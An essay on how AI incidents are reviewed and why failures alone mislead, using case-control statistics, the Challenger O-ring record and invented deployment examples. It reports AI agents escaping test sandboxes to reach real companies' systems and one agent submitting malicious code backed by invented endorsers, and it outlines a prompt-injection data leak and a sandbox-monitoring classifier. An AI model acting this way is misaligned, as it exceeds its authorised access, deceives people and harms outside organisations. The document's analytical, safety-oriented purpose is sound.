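# Comparison cases in AI incident analysis: what failures alone can and cannot teach

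## How AI incidents are reviewed, and which cases are missing

An AI incident review is an inquiry into an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. Reviewers work out what happened and why, then usually recommend a safeguard to install or a check to make before the next run. The method comes from older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and health care, where investigators have long collected and studied accident reports. In *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI post that launched the public AI Incident Database, Sean McGregor gave the reason for copying these industries: "Avoiding repeated AI failures requires making past failures known." McGregor credited incident-driven improvements in aviation with cutting fatalities eightyfold since 1970.

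It is unclear how much reviewers can learn from failures alone, because a reviewer who studies only the deployments that failed never sees the ones where people worked in the same way and nothing went wrong.

### Who carries out a review

AI developers often review their own incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation.

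Evaluators, the organisations that test other people's models, also review their own incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its *Incident Report* after agents in one of its tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Evaluators can also investigate a developer from outside, as METR, an independent evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did after the Hugging Face break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. On July 28, 2026, METR published an outline of the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log AI incidents systematically and to have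 the most serious ones examined in depth, preferably by independent researchers.

Regulators mostly review incidents by reading reports, some of which the law now requires. In its report template, the European Commission asks companies "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

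Of the people who review incidents, the editors of public databases are the least directly involved. They collect what others have published and sort it so that people can search it. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database from press reports and public documents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, relies on news coverage. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and only the first two enter the monitor. Neither group investigates causes in the way Anthropic or AISI did, but engineers and risk officers can consult their collections before building something. In McGregor's example, a product manager planning a recommender system for children finds an earlier case of YouTube Kids recommending inappropriate content and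 writes requirements to prevent a repeat.

Reviews also differ in purpose. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) distinguish safety learning from accountability, which means corrective action or penalties for whoever was responsible. They find that few reporting systems achieve both, because people who fear a fine have a reason to keep quiet. An inquiry into blame can reasonably examine only the event that did the damage, but learning which practices prevent damage requires looking at other events as well.

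### From a chain of events to a recommended practice

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the method for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as browsers and code. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes and sorts those causes into three groups. System factors are choices made in training and design, such as the training data and the developer's standing instructions to the model. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent meets in a particular use. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles the task, such as misreading a request, and are the causes closest to the harm.

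Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden malicious instructions, follows them, and sends a user's private data to a stranger. Poor filtering of the agent's inputs is a system factor, and the malicious page is a contextual one. The developer can address the first by improving the filter, and the company running the agent can address the second by blocking sites known to carry such text. Ezell and colleagues regard these factors as hypotheses. To test them, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public databases lack much of this material.

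In the most serious of Anthropic's three incidents, the test involved breaking into a fictional company whose name happened to match a real website. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. When the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, it found the real company instead and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. After reconstructing these events, Anthropic's reviewers looked for measures that could have prevented them. They named validating every internet path before a test begins, monitoring the logs live, and reading transcripts or network records more thoroughly. They also thought the model might have behaved differently if the prompt had told it that it was online.

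Anthropic also drew a broader conclusion, that test environments for powerful agents increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in, and it urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. It has since added an automated classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that watches for a model aggressively probing its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

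AISI's reviewers took the same approach to a different event. They had run a test 122 times and found unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. They attributed these actions to several factors, including an agent that pursued its goal persistently, a hard and sometimes misconfigured task, and open internet access without purpose-built monitoring. They drew three lessons, on network access, real-time monitoring and evaluation design. In October 2026, AISI published a further post on why the model had acted as it did.

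Any recommendation of this kind involves two claims. The first is that the safeguard would probably have prevented this particular harm, and good logs can support that strongly. The second is that teams that adopt the safeguard will have fewer incidents than teams that do not, and supporting that requires information about other teams. Anthropic's reviewers were similarly careful about generalizing from their cases. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it had concluded that its target was real, which fits the idea that more advanced models respond better, but the reviewers warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that they would need more tests to be confident.

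### Five kinds of case

Sources use "incident" to mean different things, so the main terms are defined here. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A *near-miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard, someone's intervention, or luck. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not it has led to any event yet; the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests was a hazard before any model used it. A *false alarm* is a warning or report that, when checked, turns out to involve no hazard. An *uneventful deployment* is a use or run of a system with no known incident or near-miss.

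The last definition depends on what people know. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April 2026, and the company found them in late July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. For about three months, anyone counting would have classed those runs as uneventful.

The OECD, which runs one of the two best-known public catalogues, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm has occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It uses "AI hazard" for cases that could plausibly lead to such harm but have not, including near-misses.

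The AI Incident Database uses a broader definition that counts "near harm" as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) reserves that label for events that an outside factor stopped. For example, it is near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. Both would be near-misses in the sense used here.

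| Term used here | AI Incident Database | OECD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident | Incident | AI incident |
| Near-miss | Incident if an outside factor prevented the harm; usually not if a built-in safeguard did | AI hazard |
| Hazard | Issue | AI hazard |
| False alarm | No category | No category |
| Uneventful deployment | No category | No category |

The label for the AISI case depends on which definition is used. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found limited real-world effects in contained circumstances and no resulting real-world harm. Its reviewers called the episode an incident. By the definitions above it is closer to a near-miss. Under the OECD's terms it would be a hazard, and the AI Incident Database's editors could plausibly list it as near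 harm, since the maintainer was independent of the system. Wei and Heim would also call it an incident, because their working definition includes near-misses. In aviation, an event with substantial damage or loss of life is an "accident", and an "incident" is an event that only raised the risk of one.

### The empty column

Here, a *practice* means a safeguard or way of working whose effect on harm is in question, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible. For any practice, each deployment in a group belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether it used the practice and whether harm occurred.

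| | Harm | No harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Practice present** | A: incidents that happened despite the practice | B: deployments with the practice and without harm |
| **Practice absent** | C: incidents where the practice was missing | D: deployments without the practice and without harm |

A review of failures fills cells A and C but leaves the right-hand column, B and D, blank. Near-misses, false alarms and uneventful deployments all belong in that column, though they differ greatly as comparisons for an incident.

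In an invented example, a reviewer collects 40 deployments in which a coding agent destroyed a customer's data. In 32 of them (C), no person had to approve the agent's irreversible actions; in the other 8 (A), someone did. The reviewer reports that four out of five failures lacked human approval and recommends that everyone introduce it. The same companies had another 960 deployments that gave no trouble, which the reviewer never looked at. The same 40 failures could imply very different failure rates, depending on how many of those 960 also ran without approval. If 768 did, the failure rate was 4% with or without approval. If only 192 did, it was about 14% without approval and 1% with it. If 912 did, deployments with approval failed about four times as often as those without.

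The recommendation may still be sound, perhaps because the logs show that anyone who read the agent's command would have refused it. But "four out of five" doesn't support it unless we know the share among the 960. Analysts face the same problem when they work across a whole catalogue of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that incident reports could help flag whether models without certain safeguards are "disproportionately implicated in harm", but an analyst can't tell whether a share is disproportionate without knowing how common such models are where nothing went wrong.

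That information is scarce. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that people seldom report safeguards that hold, which are the cases in cell B. The AI Incident Database's rule about built-in safeguards deliberately excludes some of the same cases. The robot that shut itself down, for example, belongs in B but is usually not recorded as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near-misses, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

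Several kinds of evidence bear on how much reviewers can learn about a practice from failures alone, and what changes when they add some cases that did not fail. The first is the incident catalogues themselves. Observational studies compare deployed systems that did harm with others that did not. Some organisations keep records of near-misses and of true and false alarms. The agent incidents of 2026 left many runs of the same task, which investigators can compare or, in some cases, repeat with one condition changed. Experiments have also tested whether reviewers learn more when they examine successes as well as failures.

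## Theory: what can be inferred from failures alone

Researchers call it *selection on the outcome* when someone collects cases because they turned out a certain way. A review that contains only incidents is a clear example. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, relates the share of incidents that lacked a practice to the risk of harm with and without it.

### From the share of failures to the risk of failure

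Let *s* be the share of incidents that lacked the practice, *q* the share of all deployments that lacked it, and *h* the overall risk of harm. Bayes' rule then gives:

- risk without the practice = *s* × *h* / *q*
- risk with the practice = (1 − *s*) × *h* / (1 − *q*)

Dividing one by the other removes *h*:

risk ratio = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

The term *s* / (1 − *s*) is the odds of lacking the practice among incidents, and *q* / (1 − *q*) is the same odds among all deployments. So a reviewer doesn't need to know how often systems fail. But *q* can't be estimated from incidents alone, however many there are, so the reviewer needs another source for it.

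Suppose a reviewer has 50 incidents in which an agent did something irreversible, and in 40 of them the action required no approval. Among the incidents, the odds that no approval was required are 40 to 10, or 4. If the incidents arose in 10,000 deployments, that count is consistent with any of the following.

| Share of all deployments without approval | Risk without approval | Risk with approval | Odds ratio for lacking approval |
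| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40 in 5,000 (0.8%) | 10 in 5,000 (0.2%) | 4 |
| 80% | 40 in 8,000 (0.5%) | 10 in 2,000 (0.5%) | 1 |
| 95% | 40 in 9,500 (0.42%) | 10 in 500 (2%) | 0.21 |

At 95% the lesson reverses, and that figure isn't far-fetched. When a safeguard is new, most deployments lack it, so most incidents will probably lack it too, even if it does nothing. (An odds ratio of 0.21 wouldn't prove that approval causes harm. Companies might require approval mainly where an agent can do the most damage, and a fair comparison would have to allow for that.)

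A rough estimate of *q* can be enough, because the direction of the association depends only on whether *q* is above or below 80%, the share among the incidents. A reviewer who is confident that no more than half of all deployments lack approval can therefore conclude that lacking approval is associated with more incidents. But fifty incidents are a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for 40 out of 50 is about 67% to 89%, so if *q* were 75%, the sample would be too small to establish the direction.

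Comparing incidents with one another doesn't solve this problem and can produce a false pattern. Suppose weak passwords affect 100 of 1,000 deployments, poor input filtering also affects 100, and 10 deployments have both. If either flaw is enough to cause an incident, there will be 190 incidents. Poor filtering will be present in only 10 of the 100 incidents with weak passwords, but in all 90 of the incidents with strong passwords. An analyst who saw only the incidents would conclude that poor filtering goes with strong passwords, although the two flaws are unrelated across the 1,000 deployments. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician, described this effect in hospital patients in 1946.

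### Why a sample of harmless cases is enough

Surveying every deployment to find *q* is usually impractical. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases, so they use case-control studies, which start from people with and without the disease and compare how often some earlier factor was present in each group. Researchers often choose this design because it needs far fewer people (Kerr, Greenland and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*).

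It works because the odds ratio is the same whether we compare the odds of harm with and without the practice, or the odds of the practice with and without harm. In the four cells from the previous section, A and B had the practice, C and D lacked it, and harm occurred in A and C.

- A researcher who samples by practice follows deployments forward and compares the odds of harm, which are C/D without the practice and A/B with it. The ratio is (C/D) ÷ (A/B) = BC/AD.
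- A researcher who samples by outcome looks back and compares the odds of lacking the practice, which are C/A among incidents and D/B among harmless deployments. The ratio is (C/A) ÷ (D/B) = BC/AD.

Suppose the researcher looking back can examine only a fraction *f* of the harmless deployments. The sample will contain about *f*B deployments with the practice and *f*D without it, and *f* cancels out of the ratio. This requires *f* to be the same for both groups, so the practice must not make a harmless deployment easier or harder to find.

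The statistician Jerome Cornfield set out the method in 1951, applying it to cancers of the lung, breast and cervix. He also showed why the result is easy to interpret when a disease is rare. The risk ratio is C/(C + D) divided by A/(A + B). If harm is rare, C is much smaller than D and A is much smaller than B, so the risk ratio is very nearly (C/D) ÷ (A/B), which is the odds ratio.

In the example where half of all deployments lacked approval, 9,950 deployments did no harm. A random sample of 200 of them would include about 100 with approval and 100 without. Comparing these with the 50 incidents gives an odds ratio of about 4, using 250 records instead of 10,000. The 95% interval is about 1.9 to 8.4. Examining all 9,950 harmless deployments would narrow it only to about 2.0 to 8.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten incidents with approval.

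The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when harm is rare, but the gap widens as harm becomes more common. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, use the example of a trait that raises the risk of a disease from 1% to 2.5%. The risk ratio is 2.5 and the odds ratio is 2.54, which is close enough for most purposes. If an agent misbehaved in 30% of test runs without a safeguard and 10% with it, the risk ratio would be 3 and the odds ratio almost 3.9. The difference could matter for tests like AISI's, where unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of 122 runs.

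Whether the rarity condition is needed also depends on how the researcher picks the comparison cases. Miettinen (1976), in *Estimability and estimation in case-referent studies*, showed that a study of this kind can estimate the ratio of incidence rates (new cases per unit of time at risk) without assuming that the disease is rare. Kerr and colleagues give the conditions. If the comparison cases are a sample of everyone, whatever happened to them later, the odds ratio estimates the risk ratio, as in the Bayes calculation above. If the researcher samples from those still at risk at the time of each incident, the odds ratio estimates the rate ratio, provided that the rate ratio stays constant and the analysis accounts for timing.

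Timing matters most while a practice is spreading. In a numerical example from Kerr and colleagues, the true rate ratio stays at 2.5 while people keep moving into the exposed group over three weeks. An analysis that ignores time gives a ratio of 2.31. The error is modest, but AI companies may change their safeguards just as quickly.

An odds ratio doesn't give the absolute risk. A ratio of 4 might mean 0.8% against 0.2%, or eight in a million against two in a million, and a company deciding whether to pay for a safeguard would want to know which. Cornfield showed that an outside estimate of the overall rate is enough to calculate the absolute risks.

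### The Challenger flights

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart less than two minutes after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers and managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had held a three-hour teleconference about whether the forecast temperature of around 31°F would affect the O-rings.

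Inspectors had examined the rings after 23 of the 24 earlier flights; the hardware from the other flight was lost at sea. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the managers had compared temperatures only among flights with ring damage. The full record below comes from Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*.

| | Flights | Temperature at launch (°F) |
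| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring damage | 7 | 53 (two rings), 57, 58, 63, 70, 70, 75 (two rings) |
| No ring damage | 16 | 66, 67, 67, 67, 68, 69, 70, 70, 72, 73, 75, 76, 76, 78, 79, 81 |

Among the seven damaged flights, there is little apparent relation between temperature and damage. The two worst cases are the coldest and the warmest of the seven, and a straight line fitted to the number of damaged rings against temperature is almost flat. The relation appears when the 16 undamaged flights are included, because all of them launched at 66°F or above. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. (The Commission wrote three of twenty, apparently counting the flight with no data.) If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times.

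The conclusion from the damaged flights alone also depended on the result of a single flight. In the teaching note *'Challenger'*, Cherry asks how people would have read the plot if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two. The coldest flight would then have stood out as the worst, and they might have reached the right answer even though the plot left out the undamaged flights.

Cherry reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, who analysed the record with logistic regression, a method that relates the probability of an event to some measured quantity. The shuttle had six primary O-rings in the joints concerned. Simonoff's fit to the 23 flights is:

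log odds that a given ring suffers damage = 5.085 − 0.1156 × temperature in °F

Each additional degree lowers the odds of damage by about 11%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 19%. At 31°F the formula gives each ring a 0.82 probability of damage. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* reports the same coefficients and the same 0.82. It also fits a second version of the data, which seems to count damage differently and gives 0.99. Simonoff gets 0.96 after leaving out the 75°F flight on which two of the six rings were damaged. That flight is a clear outlier, because the model gave each ring less than a 3% chance of damage.

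These figures are all extrapolations to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, which was at 53°F. They also concern damage to a ring, which is much less serious than the loss of a shuttle. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced that lower bound to 2%.

### What the engineers knew

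Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, reject the popular account that the Challenger engineers had all the data and only failed to draw the right graph. Edward Tufte made the case for that account in *Visual Explanations* (1997), arguing that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a proper scatterplot.

According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers knew the ring temperature for only two flights, 53°F in January 1985 and 75°F that October. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at every launch, along with much other information, and received none of it. Air temperatures alone wouldn't have settled the matter. At the January launch the air was 64°F, but the rings were 11 degrees colder after days in the cold. Robison and colleagues say that Tufte's graph mixes the two kinds of temperature and scores all damage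 together, although the engineers were worried specifically about gas blowing past a ring that had failed to seal.

Boisjoly had an obvious stake in this, and accounts of the evening conflict. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley write that a plot of the damaged flights played an important part in the discussion. But Simonoff notes that two Thiokol employees supplied the damaged-only table later, as an example of the reasoning, and that the charts Thiokol faxed to NASA were even less informative.

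I would put the error earlier than the teleconference.

 

Whichever account is right, the Presidential Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever carefully analyzed the flight history, which would have revealed the link with cold. Until January 1985 nobody had considered temperature a likely cause, so nobody had worked out ring temperatures for the flights that went well. Reviewers of AI incidents can easily have the same problem, because they may not learn which setting mattered until the logs of the uneventful runs are gone.

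NASA also made the opposite mistake of learning only from successes. Shuttles kept returning with eroded rings, and managers took each safe return as a reason to accept more erosion on the next flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette." Jerker Denrell showed in 2003 how the same bias misleads people who study business, because they mostly see the companies that survived. Suppose 100 companies take a gamble that doubles the profits of half of them and bankrupts the rest, while 100 others play safe and earn an ordinary profit. Anyone who surveys the surviving companies will find that the 50 remaining gamblers earn twice as much as the cautious companies, and may well recommend the gamble.

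### What a single failure can establish

Even without a proper comparison group, the Thiokol engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them. Their evidence was one alarming flight, one milder one and a bench test. On the alarming flight, in January 1985, gas blew past the primary ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it, over 80 degrees of arc in one joint and 110 in the other. The milder flight, in October, left a light grey trace over 30 to 40 degrees of arc.

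For the bench test, the engineer Arnie Thompson squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved them slightly apart, to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. This gave the engineers a mechanism by showing that cold rubber springs back too slowly to fill the gap.

Robison and colleagues concede that two flights are weak grounds for a general conclusion. They argue that engineers who are unsure should avoid unusual risks, which seems right when the alternative is to wait a few hours for warmer weather. But the engineers couldn't be sure from the mechanism how the joint would behave in use. Thiokol had also fired four motors on the ground with the rings at 47 to 50°F, and the rings had held.

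A single failure can also refute a claim of safety. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the joint would close under pressure. In 1977 engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times ignition pressure, and the joint opened. They didn't need a comparison group to learn from this, because one counterexample refutes a claim that something can't happen. Similarly, when Anthropic's model reached a real company's systems, that alone showed that the test environment was not isolated.

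It is harder to infer from a failure which remedy will work. After soot turned up behind a primary ring in August 1984, NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure of the pre-flight leak check from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, because at the lower pressure the putty in the joint could hide a badly seated ring. The engineers expected the higher pressure to push some rings out of position and make erosion more likely. They asked for tests of the putty, but nobody approved any. According to Robison and colleagues, it is therefore impossible to say whether the later damage came from the higher pressure, the putty, both, or something else. Requiring human approval of an agent's actions could also have side effects, since people who see hundreds of requests a day might stop reading them.

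### Testing whether a condition is necessary

Political scientists have long argued about selection on the outcome, because revolutions and economic miracles are rare and researchers are tempted to study only the places where they happened. In 1990 Barbara Geddes examined the belief, based largely on a few fast-growing East Asian economies, that repressing labour unions helps developing countries grow. When she looked at a broader set of developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared.

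Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba turned the warning into a general rule in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994). They argued that a study can't measure what caused an outcome if every case has that outcome. They added that milder forms of selection on the outcome tend to make real effects look smaller, as happened to the effect of temperature among the seven damaged flights.

Douglas Dion answered in 1998 that the rule is too broad. Cases with an outcome are the right ones to study when the claim is that a condition is *necessary* for that outcome, because a single such case without the condition refutes the claim. Dion used Bayes' theorem to argue that a few such cases can also strongly support it. Suppose half of all deployments lack approval, and a reviewer thinks missing approval is equally likely to be necessary for a certain harm or irrelevant to it. If five incidents of that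 harm in a row lacked approval, the probability that missing approval is necessary rises from 50% to 97%.

That calculation depends on the background share. If 95% of deployments lack approval, five such incidents raise the probability only to 56%, and the reviewer would need 58 in a row to pass 95%. Dion's argument justifies looking only at failures, but the reviewer still has to know something about other deployments to judge how strong the evidence from those failures is.

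Necessity is also an odd standard for a safeguard. If a harm happens only where approval is missing, then approval always prevents it. In the example of 50 incidents, ten had approval, so a reviewer can tell from the failures alone that approval does not always prevent the harm. But approval might still cut the risk by three quarters, as it does if half of all deployments lack it. A useless practice that nobody has adopted would also pass the test, since every incident would lack it.

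### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a different reason for studying single accidents closely. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents in complex systems happen even though every component works as specified. A standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought it most likely that the software registered the jolt of the landing legs unfolding as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground.

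Tallying failed components would miss an accident like this. Leveson says investigators should ask which constraints should have kept the system safe, who or what was supposed to enforce them, and why that didn't work, including at the level of managers and regulators. Leveson also argues that technology now changes so fast that experience with older systems is a poor guide to new ones. If so, by the time a reviewer has enough incidents to calculate a precise odds ratio, the system it describes may no longer be in use.

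Systems analysis suits AI agents well. The most serious of Anthropic's incidents had several causes, and counting missing safeguards would reveal little about how those causes combined. But an investigator who starts from an accident and looks for weak oversight will nearly always find some, and organisations that have had no accidents may have oversight that is just as weak. A systems analysis can show convincingly how a missing constraint led to one accident, but not whether adding that constraint makes other teams safer.

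## Theory: which comparison case answers which question

How useful a safeguard appears can depend heavily on which harmless cases a reviewer compares with the incidents. The same problem arises in hospital research. In *Control-group selection importance in studies of antimicrobial resistance*, Harris, Samore and colleagues (2002) studied whether earlier treatment with the antibiotic imipenem was a risk factor for infection with a bacterium resistant to it. The odds ratio was 27.1 when they compared patients who had the resistant bacterium with patients who had a form that imipenem still kills, but 6.34 when they compared them with the wider group among whom the infections had arisen.

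The likely reason is that imipenem clears the ordinary form, so people who still have that form have seldom taken the drug. Using them as the comparison group exaggerates the link between the drug and resistance. A reviewer who compares AI incidents only with near-misses can make a similar mistake, and can even get the direction of an effect wrong.

### What makes a comparison fair

Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues (1992) give three principles in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. I. Principles*. Comparison cases should come from the same source population as the incidents, other causes of harm should not distort the comparison, and the information should be equally accurate for incidents and comparison cases. They don't require a study to meet all three fully, since the principles can conflict and a study that departs slightly from one may still be worth doing.

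A deployment belongs to the source population if it would have entered the study as an incident had it gone wrong. The source population is fairly easy to identify for Anthropic's review, because the company searched its own test runs and would have counted a break-in from any of them. A random sample of the other runs would make a good comparison group. Identifying the source population is much harder for a catalogue that editors build from press reports, because it includes every deployment that would have made the news if it had failed, and nobody has a list of those.

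Wacholder and colleagues give the example of male infertility. Infertile men become cases only if they want children and see a doctor about it, so the comparison group should be men who would also have seen a doctor if they were infertile. Otherwise, anything associated with visiting doctors will look like a cause of infertility. Similarly, if a reviewer's incidents all come from companies that publish their failures, and the comparison deployments come from companies that don't, practices common at companies that publish will look like causes of failure.

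Reviewers can narrow the source population as long as they apply the same rule to incidents and comparison cases. An agent with read-only access can't delete a customer's data, so a study of deletions can leave out read-only deployments. But if a reviewer excludes deployments that recently changed models from the comparison cases and not from the incidents, the result will be biased for any practice that tends to change along with the model. A comparison case only has to be free of the harm. If the reviewer picks only the best-run deployments, every good habit will seem to prevent incidents.

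### Sampling on the day of the incident

Because the source population changes over time, a reviewer can list, for each incident, the deployments that were running that day and had not yet failed, then pick one or more at random for comparison. Epidemiologists call that list the *risk set*.

Suppose a practice has no effect on incidents but spreads from 20% of deployments in January to 80% in December. Models improve over the same year, so 30 of the 40 incidents happen in January and ten in December. About 26 of the 40 deployments with incidents will lack the practice. A reviewer who samples the deployments running in December will find that only 20% lack it and will get an odds ratio of about 7.4, making the useless practice look protective. If the reviewer instead draws one comparison deployment from the day of each incident, about 26 of those 40 will also lack the practice, and the odds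 ratio will be 1.

A deployment that fails in June can serve as a comparison case for an incident in March, because in March it was still running without harm. *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. III. Design Options* (Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues, 1992) says that what happens to a subject later should not influence the sampling, and it allows the same subject to serve as the comparison for several cases.

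### Equal accuracy

Reviewers usually read incident logs line by line but may only skim the logs of uneventful deployments. Suppose half the deployments in each group lacked approval. If the reviewer spots every missing approval among the incidents but overlooks two in five among the uneventful deployments, the recorded rates will be 50% and 30%, and the odds ratio will be 2.3 instead of 1.

Equal errors in both groups are safer than unequal ones because they generally only weaken a real association, whereas unequal errors can create one where none exists. But equalizing the errors doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. In an example from Wacholder and colleagues, the true odds ratio is 6. If researchers record the wrong exposure for a fifth of the exposed and a fifth of the unexposed people with the disease, and for nobody else, they get 3.2. If they make the same errors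 for people without the disease too, they get 2.7.

Interviews may have the same problem as logs, since engineers who have just been through an incident have had reason to go over every decision that led to it. Epidemiologists long had the same worry about patients, but most studies available in 1992 suggested that differences in recall did not cause serious distortion. Wacholder and colleagues warn that a researcher who picks an unsuitable comparison group to avoid recall bias may end up with a worse study.

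### Matched pairs

A reviewer can deal with some confounders by matching, for example by pairing each incident with an uneventful deployment of the same model on the same kind of task in the same month. Here is an invented set of 40 such pairs.

| | Partner lacked the practice | Partner had the practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Incident lacked the practice** | 10 pairs | 15 pairs |
| **Incident had the practice** | 5 pairs | 10 pairs |

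The odds ratio for lacking the practice is 15 / 5 = 3. The calculation excludes the 20 pairs in which both deployments lacked the practice or both had it.

To see why, take a single pair. Let *p* be the probability that the incident lacked the practice and *r* the probability that its partner did. Then:

- probability that only the incident lacked it = *p* × (1 − *r*)
- probability that only the partner lacked it = (1 − *p*) × *r*

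Dividing the first line by the second gives [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*r* / (1 − *r*)], which is the odds ratio. The practice may be common among customer-service agents and rare among coding agents, so *r* can vary widely between pairs. The pairs in which only one deployment has the practice will still split in that proportion, as long as the odds ratio is the same for every pair. A pair in which both deployments or neither have the practice helps show how common it is in that kind of deployment, but doesn't compare a deployment that has it with one that doesn't.

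With only 20 pairs left, the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 8.3. If the practice had no effect, about one study in 25 would still show a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5.

Matching alone does not remove confounding. *Analysis of matched case-control studies* (Pearce, 2016) shows this with an invented population in which an exposure doubles the odds of disease among both the young and the old. Most of the cases are old, and old people are less often exposed, so the crude odds ratio for the whole population is 0.86. Choosing comparison people to match the ages of the cases raises the crude odds ratio to 1.68, but only an analysis within each age group gives the correct value of 2.

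Matching makes the comparison cases resemble the incidents in the practice being studied, as well as in the matched features. In Pearce's other example, a researcher studies whether poverty raises the risk of death by comparing each dead person with a living sibling. Because poverty runs in families, the two groups will contain about the same share of poor people, and poverty will seem to have little effect on the risk of death.

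Deployments from the same company tend to be alike, as siblings are. Suppose a reviewer pairs each of 400 incidents with a partner deployment from the same company. Most companies require approval everywhere or nowhere, so the two deployments match in 380 pairs, with both requiring approval in 190 and neither requiring it in 190. In the other 20 pairs, as before, only the incident lacked approval in 15 and only the partner lacked it in 5. The matched odds ratio is still 15/5, or 3. An analyst who ignores the pairing will find that 205 of the 400 incidents and 195 of the 400 partners lacked approval, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.1.

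The analyst doesn't always have to keep the individual pairs. If the reviewer matched only on broad features, such as the model and the quarter, the analyst can group all the deployments that share those features and compare within groups. Pearce points out that this can be slightly more precise than keeping the pairs. Pairs from the same company generally have to stay as pairs, or at least be compared within their company, because each company may have had only one incident.

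### Matching too closely

Matching can also leave much of the data unused. With the 400 same-company pairs, the reviewer examined 800 deployments but can use only 40 of them to estimate the effect. That loss may be worthwhile if companies differ in ways that affect harm and are hard to measure, but otherwise it is a waste.

Epidemiologists use *overmatching* for this kind of loss and for a more serious error, matching on a consequence of the practice. Wacholder and colleagues illustrate this error with oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining. Oestrogen can make the lining overgrow, and overgrowth can lead to cancer. If a researcher matches each woman with the cancer to a woman with the same degree of overgrowth, the comparison leaves out most of oestrogen's effect, so the estimate is too low. Analysts can't correct this afterwards because the women who would have shown the difference were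 never in the study.

The same error is easy to make with AI agents because it can look like extra care. Suppose a company issues short-lived credentials so that fewer of its agents reach the production database. A reviewer studying deleted data might want comparison deployments that are "as similar as possible" and so choose ones where the agent also reached that database. This hides the main way short-lived credentials prevent deletions, which is by keeping agents out of the database. Before matching on a feature, the reviewer should ask whether the practice being studied could have changed it.

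### Uneventful deployments

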